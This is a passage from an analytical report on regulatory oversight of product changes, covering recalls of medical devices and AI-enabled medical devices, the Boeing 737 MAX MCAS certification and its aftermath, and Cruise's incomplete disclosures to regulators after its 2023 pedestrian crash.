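Some changes probably did cause recalls. In 2010 the FDA approved a new design for the bend relief on the HeartMate II, a pump that supports a failing heart. Two years later the maker began a class I recall because bend reliefs were coming loose. The FDA's recall entry doesn't mention the redesign, so researchers can rarely trace a recall to a particular change. Across thousands of supplements, sales could also help explain the link with recalls. When a device is widely used, its maker has more reasons to adjust how it is manufactured, and two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes. Doctors also have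 more chances to notice a fault.

Panel-track supplements, which are mainly for new indications, are the most relevant to scope expansions and the only kind that must include clinical data. Only 132 supplements, or 1.2% of the total, were panel-track. After accounting for the total number of supplements and whether a device was cardiovascular, Dubin and colleagues found no separate link between panel-track supplements and recalls. They suggested that the required clinical data may have helped prevent recalls, since these changes are riskier than most.

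That is possible, but the result is weak evidence for it. The total appears to include the panel-track supplements, so the separate estimate for them measures whether they are riskier than an average supplement. They could carry the same 28% extra risk as any other supplement and still show no separate link. Before adjustment for other factors, each extra panel-track supplement a year was associated with a 56% higher risk of a class I recall (interval 23% to 99%). There was only about one such supplement for every three devices, so the adjusted analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

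Recalls are also a poor way to detect a failed new indication. Makers mostly recall devices for faults in design, manufacturing or software. Of the 132 panel-track supplements, 111 changed the labelling, and many of these may not have changed the device itself. Suppose the FDA lets a maker sell an implant for younger patients, and it works as designed but helps them less than the existing treatment. Doctors might slowly notice the poor results, but the maker would have no defect to correct.

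The Sprint Fidelis and Riata leads, wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, are stronger evidence for requiring clinical data. The FDA approved both through supplements that did not require such data. Doctors around the world implanted hundreds of thousands of the leads before the makers recalled them in 2007 and 2011, and researchers have linked them to multiple deaths. The FDA approved the Riata through the route for minor changes, which it also used for 61% of all the design changes in the 2023 study. Design was the most common cause of recalls, so the FDA may be treating too many design changes as minor.

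### AI devices with and without clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices, of which makers had recalled 60. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recall events, and better testing might have caught some of them. But another 27 events were for physical or biochemical hazards, which testing the algorithm on stored scans would not reveal.

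Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap among 903 devices.

| Clinical study in the FDA's public record | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Both teams started from the FDA's public list of AI devices, so they studied largely the same products, and their results aren't two independent confirmations. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a tool for predicting recalls that gives great weight to the number of patients in a device's trials. This isn't independent confirmation either, because the tool's developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data.

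The threefold gap in the table shrinks after adjustment for other differences between the devices. In Ren and colleagues' full model, devices with no information about a study had a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high, which includes no difference. The researchers still called this an association because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. They also estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software and has no safety reports against it. It was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost completely.

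Hardware may explain much of the original gap. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the AI devices that included hardware, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of the software-only devices. If clinical studies made no difference to recalls, but 10% of the devices with a study and half of the others included hardware, makers would recall about 3% of the devices with a study and 7% of the rest, close to the actual rates. Those proportions of hardware devices are invented, though they roughly fit the total number. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware.

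They also found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, and suggested that investors may push these companies to launch too early. That fits the theory that companies cut corners when the gain is large enough. But large publicly traded companies may also sell more scanners, have more customers to report faults, and employ more people to investigate the reports.

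"Clinical study" covers very different kinds of evidence. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Most studies that makers report use existing data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that many FDA summaries omit basic facts such as the study's design, so a maker may have run a study that researchers can't see.

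The figures in Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' list, show a higher recall rate for devices with prospective studies than for devices tested only on old data, even though prospective studies provide better evidence. Makers had recalled 4 of the 53 devices with prospective studies, including randomised trials, and 1 of the 193 with studies of old data. If recalls were unrelated to study design, at least four of the five would fall in the smaller group less than 1% of the time. There were few recalls, however, and half of the reported studies didn't state their design. The difference also doesn't show that prospective studies make devices dangerous. More likely, makers run them for devices that could do more harm.

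AI devices may also look safer than they are because most are new. Makers had recalled about 5% or 6% of them, depending on the study, compared with roughly 11% of ordinary moderate-risk devices, but many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a year or two. Their short time on sale may also have raised the share of recalls that came early. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of AI recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the usual share, but a device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fourth year.

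### Why stricter review can look worse

A comparison of the FDA's two main routes to market gives the clearest reason not to take recall rates at face value. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Makers recalled 27.1% of those with premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, and 10.7% of those with 510(k) clearance, which usually doesn't. At any given time on the market, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to have its first recall and 7.3 times as likely to have its first class I recall.

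Many earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion because they looked only at recalled devices. About 97% of recalls were for 510(k) devices, but 99% of all the devices had used that route. Some researchers had probably also counted each supplement as a new device, which made the recall rate for devices with premarket approval look much lower than it was. One earlier study had nearly 6,000 such devices in nine years, while the 2021 study found 310 in ten.

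The 2021 result doesn't mean that clinical trials are useless either. When riskier products get stricter checks, a simple comparison mixes the effect of the check with the danger of the product, a problem called confounding by risk. For example, the FDA requires premarket approval for pacemakers but only 510(k) clearance for powered wheelchairs, and a pacemaker can fail in more dangerous ways.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 devices, 200 are high-risk, and a clinical trial halves any device's chance of a recall. The regulator requires trials for most of the high-risk devices, and the makers of a few low-risk ones run trials voluntarily.

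| | With a trial | Recalled | Without a trial | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk devices | 180 | 36 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Low-risk devices | 100 | 3 (3%) | 700 | 42 (6%) |
| All devices | 280 | 39 (13.9%) | 720 | 50 (6.9%) |

Trials work equally well for both kinds of device, but devices with trials have twice the overall recall rate. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might therefore recommend ending trials.

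Comparing devices of similar risk would fix this, but it requires some high-risk devices that skipped the trial, like the 20 in the table. Very few exist in the real system, because the FDA chooses the route largely by risk. Dubin and colleagues' 2021 study adjusted for medical specialty, but devices within a specialty can differ greatly in risk, as pacemakers and blood-pressure monitors do in cardiology. The FDA also watches devices with premarket approval more closely after launch, which would raise their recall rate even if they were no more faulty.

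*Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 treatment devices that all had premarket approval, which avoids some of the problems of comparing devices approved through different routes. According to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026), 35.2% of these devices had serious recalls, and very little that was known before approval predicted which ones.

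Control groups are one exception, and the best sign in the recall literature that the quality of a trial matters. Class I recalls affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no control group, 12.4% of those compared with past patients, and 6.3% of those with a control group treated at the same time. But the researchers tested many possible predictors, so one or two would probably look important by chance. The difference may also partly reflect the type of device, since life-supporting devices had class I recalls five times as often as others, and doctors may find it harder to justify a control group when a patient could die without the device.

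The recall rate was also higher for devices that the FDA had required makers to study further after approval, at 40.0% compared with 22.6% for the rest. The FDA presumably requires these studies when it has doubts about a device, and a maker that keeps studying a device is more likely to find faults.

About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, most often the design, but half of them came more than 2.6 years after approval. The main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. By the rule of three, even a trial of 300 patients with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Even a careful reviewer could not tell from a trial that short that a part would wear out in the third year.

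### Evidence and reviewers

These records modestly support requiring clinical evidence before a device is put to a new use. AI devices with studies had fewer recalls, and high-risk devices with better trials had fewer class I recalls, but neither result is secure once differences in risk are considered. The records provide no good reason to think that requiring less evidence would be safe, because the greater risk of devices that go through premarket approval can explain their high recall rate.

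Some makers of 510(k) devices claim equivalence to several older devices at once. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) examined how the older devices related to later recalls, and a University of Minnesota summary of the work reports that recalls were more likely when a maker cited several. The university explains this by saying that a new combination of familiar devices can affect safety unexpectedly. This isn't proof, since complicated devices may need more comparisons. But it is a reason to be wary when a robotaxi company combines a record on motorways by day with a record in town at night to conclude that its cars are ready for motorways at night.

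The records show almost nothing about who should review the evidence, because the FDA made the final decision on nearly all of these devices. Ren and colleagues included whether a device was eligible for review by an accredited private organisation. Ineligible devices had a 67% higher recall risk in the full model, but the interval ran from 14% lower to five times as high. The raw recall rate was lower for ineligible devices (4.1%) than for eligible ones (5.5%). Eligibility also doesn't mean that a private reviewer examined the device. As Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023) explain in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, the law excludes permanent implants, life-supporting devices and devices without a predicate, so eligibility is partly another measure of risk.

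Comparisons with Europe, where private notified bodies certify devices, have the same weakness. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports more safety alerts and recalls for devices that the EU approved before the United States did. But the two systems have differed in the evidence they require as well as in who reviews it. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, found that makers recalled 31.5% of devices launched first outside the United States and 19.6% of those launched there first. The second group had only 46 devices, so the gap could be due to chance. A smaller share of that group were also implants or life-supporting devices. The FDA had approved every device in both groups by the time of these recalls.

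The records are even less informative about self-attestation, because researchers can't count the changes to 510(k) devices that makers record only in a letter to file. If the FDA collected even a one-line notice of each such change, researchers could compare the recalls that followed with those after changes the agency had reviewed. The FDA could also compare private reviewers with its own by randomly assigning eligible submissions between them, which would remove the confounding by risk.

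Such a trial would also need a better measure of harm than recalls. *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023) describes a proposal by X12, a US standards body for healthcare transactions, to put each device's identification code on insurance claims. Researchers could then follow what happened to patients, including those given a device for a new use, even if its maker never admitted a fault. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A maker that stopped looking for problems would then lose permission to sell the device, whereas now it may just have fewer recalls.

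## The Boeing 737 MAX investigations

Recall records rarely show what a maker knew when it changed a product, but several official teams investigating the Boeing 737 MAX examined Boeing's emails, test results and safety documents. Two of these airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had first designed the software for a rare manoeuvre at high speed, then extended it to low speed and gave it more power. Several of the officials who approved the aircraft did not know about the extension.

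### Why the aircraft needed the software

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more efficient version of its A320. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new airliner, and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low, and the previous version's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how this affected the handling. When the nose was already high relative to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), engine thrust could pitch it up further and bring the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a required FAA test involving a tight, high-speed turn, pilots also felt the resistance decrease as they pulled back on the control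 column, but regulations require it to stay smooth. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem.

Boeing then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The first version worked only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Airline pilots almost never fly turns that meet these conditions, so MCAS would seldom have activated with passengers on board.

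Even this version could be dangerous. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. One slow response doesn't show how often airline pilots would be slow, but it was a good reason to test some of them. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, though the rules did not require it to.

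### More power at low speed

Boeing later found that it also needed MCAS to meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved extending MCAS to low speeds. Slow air exerts less force on the tail, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on that movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, about half of the stabiliser's nose-down range. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall doesn't produce high g-forces. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so after these changes a single wrong reading could activate it soon after take-off.

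MCAS could also activate repeatedly. A pilot could use a switch to bring the nose back up, but MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch (FAA, 2020). If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again by the full amount. If the pilots undid only a little of the first push, a second could take the stabiliser almost to its limit. At the original setting, getting that far would have taken about eight pushes.

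When Boeing extended the use of MCAS in 2016, Boeing and the FAA had already begun to make decisions about safety and training on the assumption that it would activate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. The extension therefore raised the usual question of whether evidence for the old use still applied to the new one, even though MCAS had no legally approved scope until the FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017.

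On 28 October 2018, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia encountered the fault. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't and told the crew to cut off its electric power. They landed safely but didn't record using the cut-off switches. The next day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same aircraft crashed into the sea. In Ethiopia the following March, MCAS activated four times during a six-minute flight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault. One crew did, with the third pilot's help, but a safety assessment shouldn't depend on having an extra person in the cockpit.

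### Who knew about the extension

| Group | What they knew before the FAA certified the aircraft | What they did not know or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's programme leaders | They had approved the extension | Teal later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the "catastrophic" test result |
| Boeing's engineers and test pilots | In a June 2016 test flight, MCAS had worked against the pilot's corrections | They discussed whether this was a safety problem, and some dismissed the concern |
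| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | At least four knew of the 2012 test result, and concerns about the single sensor and repeated activation came from within this group | House investigators found no evidence that they told the FAA |
| FAA test pilots | MCAS now worked at low speed | The information did not reach the FAA's certification engineers |
| FAA certification engineers | MCAS existed | They did not know how powerful it had become |
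| FAA training specialists | MCAS existed | The officials who approved its removal from the pilots' manual learned of the extension only after the first crash |

The FAA's test pilots flew the aircraft in the last months of certification and knew about the extension, but the engineers responsible for certifying it did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The engineers didn't examine MCAS in detail until after the first crash.

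Boeing has pointed out that it told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and called it new. The House investigators accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence, but they objected to how the company had described it. In a June 2013 email, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moved the stabiliser. One of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA agreed. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline of the certification, which the House investigators quoted. It found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would activate only under limited conditions, so the FAA did not give it much attention.

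Boeing also had a large financial reason to avoid extra training. If pilots of the older 737 had needed simulator sessions before flying the MAX, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft. Southwest had firm orders for 200 and options on another 191, so the cost could have approached $400 million for one customer. This explains why Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective, but it doesn't prove that anyone hid the extension to save money.

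### How old decisions outlived their facts

The decisions about safety and training became outdated in stages:

1. Boeing's early safety work considered a weak MCAS that would rarely activate. It assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault.
2. Boeing approved the stronger version in March 2016. It did not then evaluate the system again or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.
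3. Within hours of that approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's stated reason was that MCAS worked far outside normal flight. That described the high-speed version well, but not the new one. The FAA official who agreed had not heard about the changes, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.
4. An FAA engineer reviewed the safety assessment and recommended letting Boeing oversee the system itself. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that he didn't know about its increased power either.
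5. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its tables of differences between the old and new 737s, which help determine what extra training pilots need.
6. The FAA certified the aircraft that March, and airlines began flying it in May with pilots who mostly didn't know that MCAS existed.

The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request about the manual. Either way, an official who believed the old description could reasonably agree to omit MCAS from the manual, and an engineer who believed it could reasonably leave the system to Boeing. Nobody rechecked the earlier decisions to find those that depended on the old limits.

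A written list of assumptions would have helped. If the decision on the manual had said "valid only while MCAS cannot activate in normal flight", it would have lapsed when MCAS was extended. Brundage and colleagues propose this kind of rule for AI audits.

### Was delegation to blame?

Four major inquiries examined the certification. The first was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The last was a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG. The four inquiries agreed on much of what had happened but differed on how much to blame delegation, under which Boeing's own employees made findings for the FAA.

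| Inquiry | How it worked | View of the certification process | View of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | Reviewed documents and interviewed FAA and Boeing staff over about five months | Boeing and the FAA followed the Changed Product Rule, but it didn't deal adequately with interactions between systems or with human factors | Took no position on the principle, but wanted better communication |
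| Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020 | Held collaborative discussions over six months, with instructions not to look for fault | Effective, but in need of improvement | Broadly favourable |
| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020 | Majority staff examined an estimated 600,000 pages and held about two dozen interviews over 18 months | Fundamentally flawed | Excessive, with built-in conflicts of interest |
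| Department of Transportation OIG, 2021 | Audited the certification and the FAA's oversight of Boeing | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but the guidance was inadequate for new technology in old designs | Boeing's arrangements did not ensure enough independence |

The teams disagreed partly because they had different aims. The special committee's approach may have encouraged people to speak freely, but it was poorly suited to finding concealment. The House investigators had far more internal documents and help from whistleblowers. But only the House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and they may have looked harder for misconduct than for cases where delegation worked.

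The first evidence against delegation is that House investigators found four cases in the MAX programme where Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to represent the agency's interests. In one case, Boeing realised in August 2017 that a warning light for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, which was part of the approved design, didn't work on most of the fleet. An employee acting for the FAA agreed to delay the repair until 2020 without telling the agency, and Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but someone checking on the agency's behalf should have reported that finished aircraft did not match their approved design.

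Pressure from the company may help explain such silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Employees who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, the system relies on these employees being independent, and it can't work well if many of them are afraid to speak up.

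These employees did know of the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 the group raised a concern that faulty readings might set it off. They spotted hazards that the FAA's certification engineers missed, which supports the usual argument that company engineers know the product best. But their knowledge was of little use to the FAA if they shared it only within Boeing. The House investigators noted that no specific rule required the employees to pass these concerns on.

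The other explanation is that the FAA was too little involved and communicated poorly. The strongest evidence is the decision on the pilots' manual, which FAA staff made themselves but got wrong because they had the wrong information. The international team concluded that Boeing's certification documents wouldn't have made FAA engineers aware of important details, including which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. Even if the FAA had not delegated the assessment, an engineer who read only those documents might have approved the same design.

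The team believed that, with full information, the FAA would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that pilots move with the control column. The team made this judgement after two crashes, but it seems a competent reviewer could have found the hazard earlier.

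FAA managers could also weaken a check that the agency had kept for itself. Boeing built about 40 sets of 787 wings without the copper foil that had protected them from lightning, before getting approval for the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019 because its experts feared it would increase the risk of fuel-tank ignition. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Managers may sometimes be right to overrule specialists, but ending delegation would not have changed the outcome here, because the FAA was already making the decision.

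The two explanations are largely compatible. Delegation gave Boeing more control over MCAS, and the FAA agreed to delegate because an engineer had an outdated description of the system. Boeing's employees then had no clear duty to correct that description. If the FAA had taken the work back without requiring Boeing to disclose changes to MCAS, it would still have depended on the same poor information.

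### When the FAA checked everything itself

After grounding the aircraft in March 2019, the FAA itself made every finding on the redesign of MCAS. More than 40 staff spent over 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing changed the software to compare readings from both sensors, activate only once for each high angle of attack, and always leave pilots enough control to raise the nose. Boeing and the FAA also found a separate, extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required pilots to react quickly, and Boeing added a monitor to deal with it. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

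This is good evidence that a regulator can find more if it looks harder, but the FAA knew where to look because of the two crashes. It also relied on Boeing for most of the testing. The agency's own tests took about 50 hours in flight or in simulators, while Boeing supplied data from more than 4,000 hours. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If so, Boeing interfered with the evidence on one of the assumptions that had failed in the crashes, even though no Boeing employee was making the official findings.

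The 737 MAX case shows that company engineers who see a danger may not tell the regulator, and that a fact known in one part of the regulator may not reach the others. It can't show how often delegation fails. Boeing's employees had made findings on many other aircraft and parts that caused no trouble, and the investigators had no similar airliner that the FAA had checked entirely itself. To learn whether delegation makes failures more likely, the FAA would need to compare many similar findings, as it did when it and Boeing took alternate weeks issuing airworthiness certificates.

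### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal fine, $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, and $500 million for the victims' families.

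Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner. In November 2016 he had found in a simulator that MCAS worked at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then kept this from the FAA, including when he asked for the change to the training tables two months later. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him they had extended MCAS to low speeds, and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022.

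The acquittal shows how hard it can be to punish an individual for a false assurance when knowledge is spread across a company. The engineers who understood the stronger MCAS were not the people asking to leave it out of the manual. The threat of prison for the person who signs, which California uses for robotaxi companies, works better if that person must first ask the engineers what has changed.

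The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken its agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He doubted that this served the public interest but concluded that he had no power to refuse. Families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

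The original fine was small compared with what Boeing stood to lose from simulator training. It was slightly more than the discount on Southwest's 200 firm orders. Under Polinsky and Shavell's simple rule, a fine of that size would have deterred a company trying to save $200 million only if its chance of being caught was above 80%. The full $2.5 billion would have deterred it if that chance was above 8%. But some of that money was compensation that Boeing might have owed anyway, and the investigation came only after 346 people had died.

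### Two recommendations still open

The inspector general's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The auditors found that the agency had not yet adopted a way to focus its oversight of Boeing on the greatest risks. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) quotes their conclusion that "much work remains", even after the reforms that followed the crashes.

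In June 2026 the inspector general's office still listed two recommendations as open. The first is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule, which sets when a changed aircraft must meet newer standards, so that it deals better with exceptions and with new technology in old designs. The second is for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that assesses pilot training, to document its approvals formally, record how it runs its flight tests and their results, and follow more consistent procedures across its offices. Both address some of the most important weaknesses in the MCAS case, but the second should be much easier to carry out because it mostly requires better internal procedures.

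The rule has been slow to change. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee delivered another 28 recommendations on 8 July 2026. Under its method for finding the areas that a change affects, companies would repeat the search throughout a project. A repeated search might have caught the MCAS extension, because Boeing made it four years after applying for certification. The committee also simplified one definition after regulators from several countries warned that an earlier draft was imprecise and might lead the FAA to classify fewer changes as significant.

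Under the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026), the committee could only advise the agency, and its term was due to end on 15 July. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists proposals on other subjects between July and mid-September, but none to change the Changed Product Rule. Once the FAA publishes a proposal, it must consider public comments before adopting a final version.

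## Investigations of Cruise, Volkswagen and the PIP breast implants

The FAA misjudged the 737 MAX partly because people who knew about a change to the aircraft did not tell the people approving it. Investigators of three other scandals found weaknesses in different kinds of checks. General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise gave regulators incomplete accounts of a crash, Volkswagen sold cars that could recognise an official emissions test, and the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived the private auditor that certified its breast implants.

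### Cruise gets permission to charge for more rides

In the summer of 2023, Cruise could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, but it could charge for driverless rides only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge throughout the city around the clock, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The vote gave Cruise a commercial reason to put more cars on streets where it could already operate.

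Cruise had tested the cars, and the DMV had judged whether they could drive safely on those streets. The California Public Utilities Commission left that judgement to the DMV in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). The commission reviewed Cruise's passenger safety plan, found it complete and reasonable, and set no limit on fleet size. It had no minimum standard for the cars' performance.

San Francisco's transport authorities objected. In the last seven months of 2022, people had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's. The city also reported that Cruise cars had obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. It wanted the commission to set performance measures first, keep the paid service out of downtown and peak hours, and let the fleet grow in steps. The commission found the incidents concerning but called them "anecdotes"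 that did not justify changing its decision.

The commission also rejected the city's calculation that Cruise's cars had more injury crashes than human drivers, partly because it covered only six months and about 790,000 miles. The criticism was fair, but so few miles couldn't show that the cars were safe either. At the national injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of injuring nobody over that distance. Yet the commission found it encouraging that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its permit for paid driverless rides, none of which caused injuries. The city's proposal to expand in steps was better because there was so little evidence.

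### What Cruise told regulators about the crash

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Pulling over after a collision normally improves safety by getting the car out of traffic, but not when someone is trapped underneath. Cruise could have run a free service on that street before the August vote, so the vote may not have contributed to the crash.

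Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise (2024) later published the report. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself", and discuss the dragging only if officials asked about it.

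| Agency | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed before the dragging, and nobody mentioned it | The same afternoon |
| California DMV | Most Cruise staff present said they had played the full video, with glitches; the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped | 13 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | They watched the full video without interruption and asked about the second movement | They saw it at the meeting |
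| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise described the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether it offered to show the video | 19 October |

The city officials noticed that the car had moved again, and they had Cruise replay the video as many as six times. This suggests that the DMV's staff probably never saw the ending clearly, whichever version Cruise played for them. Examining the presenter's computer couldn't settle the question. Two employees told the lawyers they had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked about the dragging.

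The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the company's fleet. While the DMV was considering whether to let Cruise run more cars, it did not know that one of the company's cars had just dragged someone along the street.

Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, which left it out. He needed approval from a company lawyer who, according to notes taken that morning, regarded the car's second movement as the "biggest issue". A week later he filed an update that repeated the account, and nobody senior reviewed it. Cruise corrected the account on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to. The threat of prosecution could not have made the paralegal report a fact he didn't know, but it might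 have made the lawyer more careful.

The omission from Cruise's written account did less damage than it could have because NHTSA already had the video. On 16 October, the agency opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

### The suspension and the fines

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department also stopped Cruise's driverless testing but still allowed tests with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). This distinction was sensible because Cruise needed to test a repair, and a human driver could stop the car from moving off again.

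San Francisco's city attorney responded by again asking the utilities commission to reverse its August decision (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

The fines were much smaller than the cost of losing the permit. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and said it had already amended four earlier crash reports. It paid the utilities commission $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a settlement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. By Polinsky and Shavell's rule, these fines, which total about $2.1 million, would deter only a lie worth less than that to the company, even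 if it were certain to be caught. The suspension and recall, by contrast, led Cruise to lay off many of its staff.

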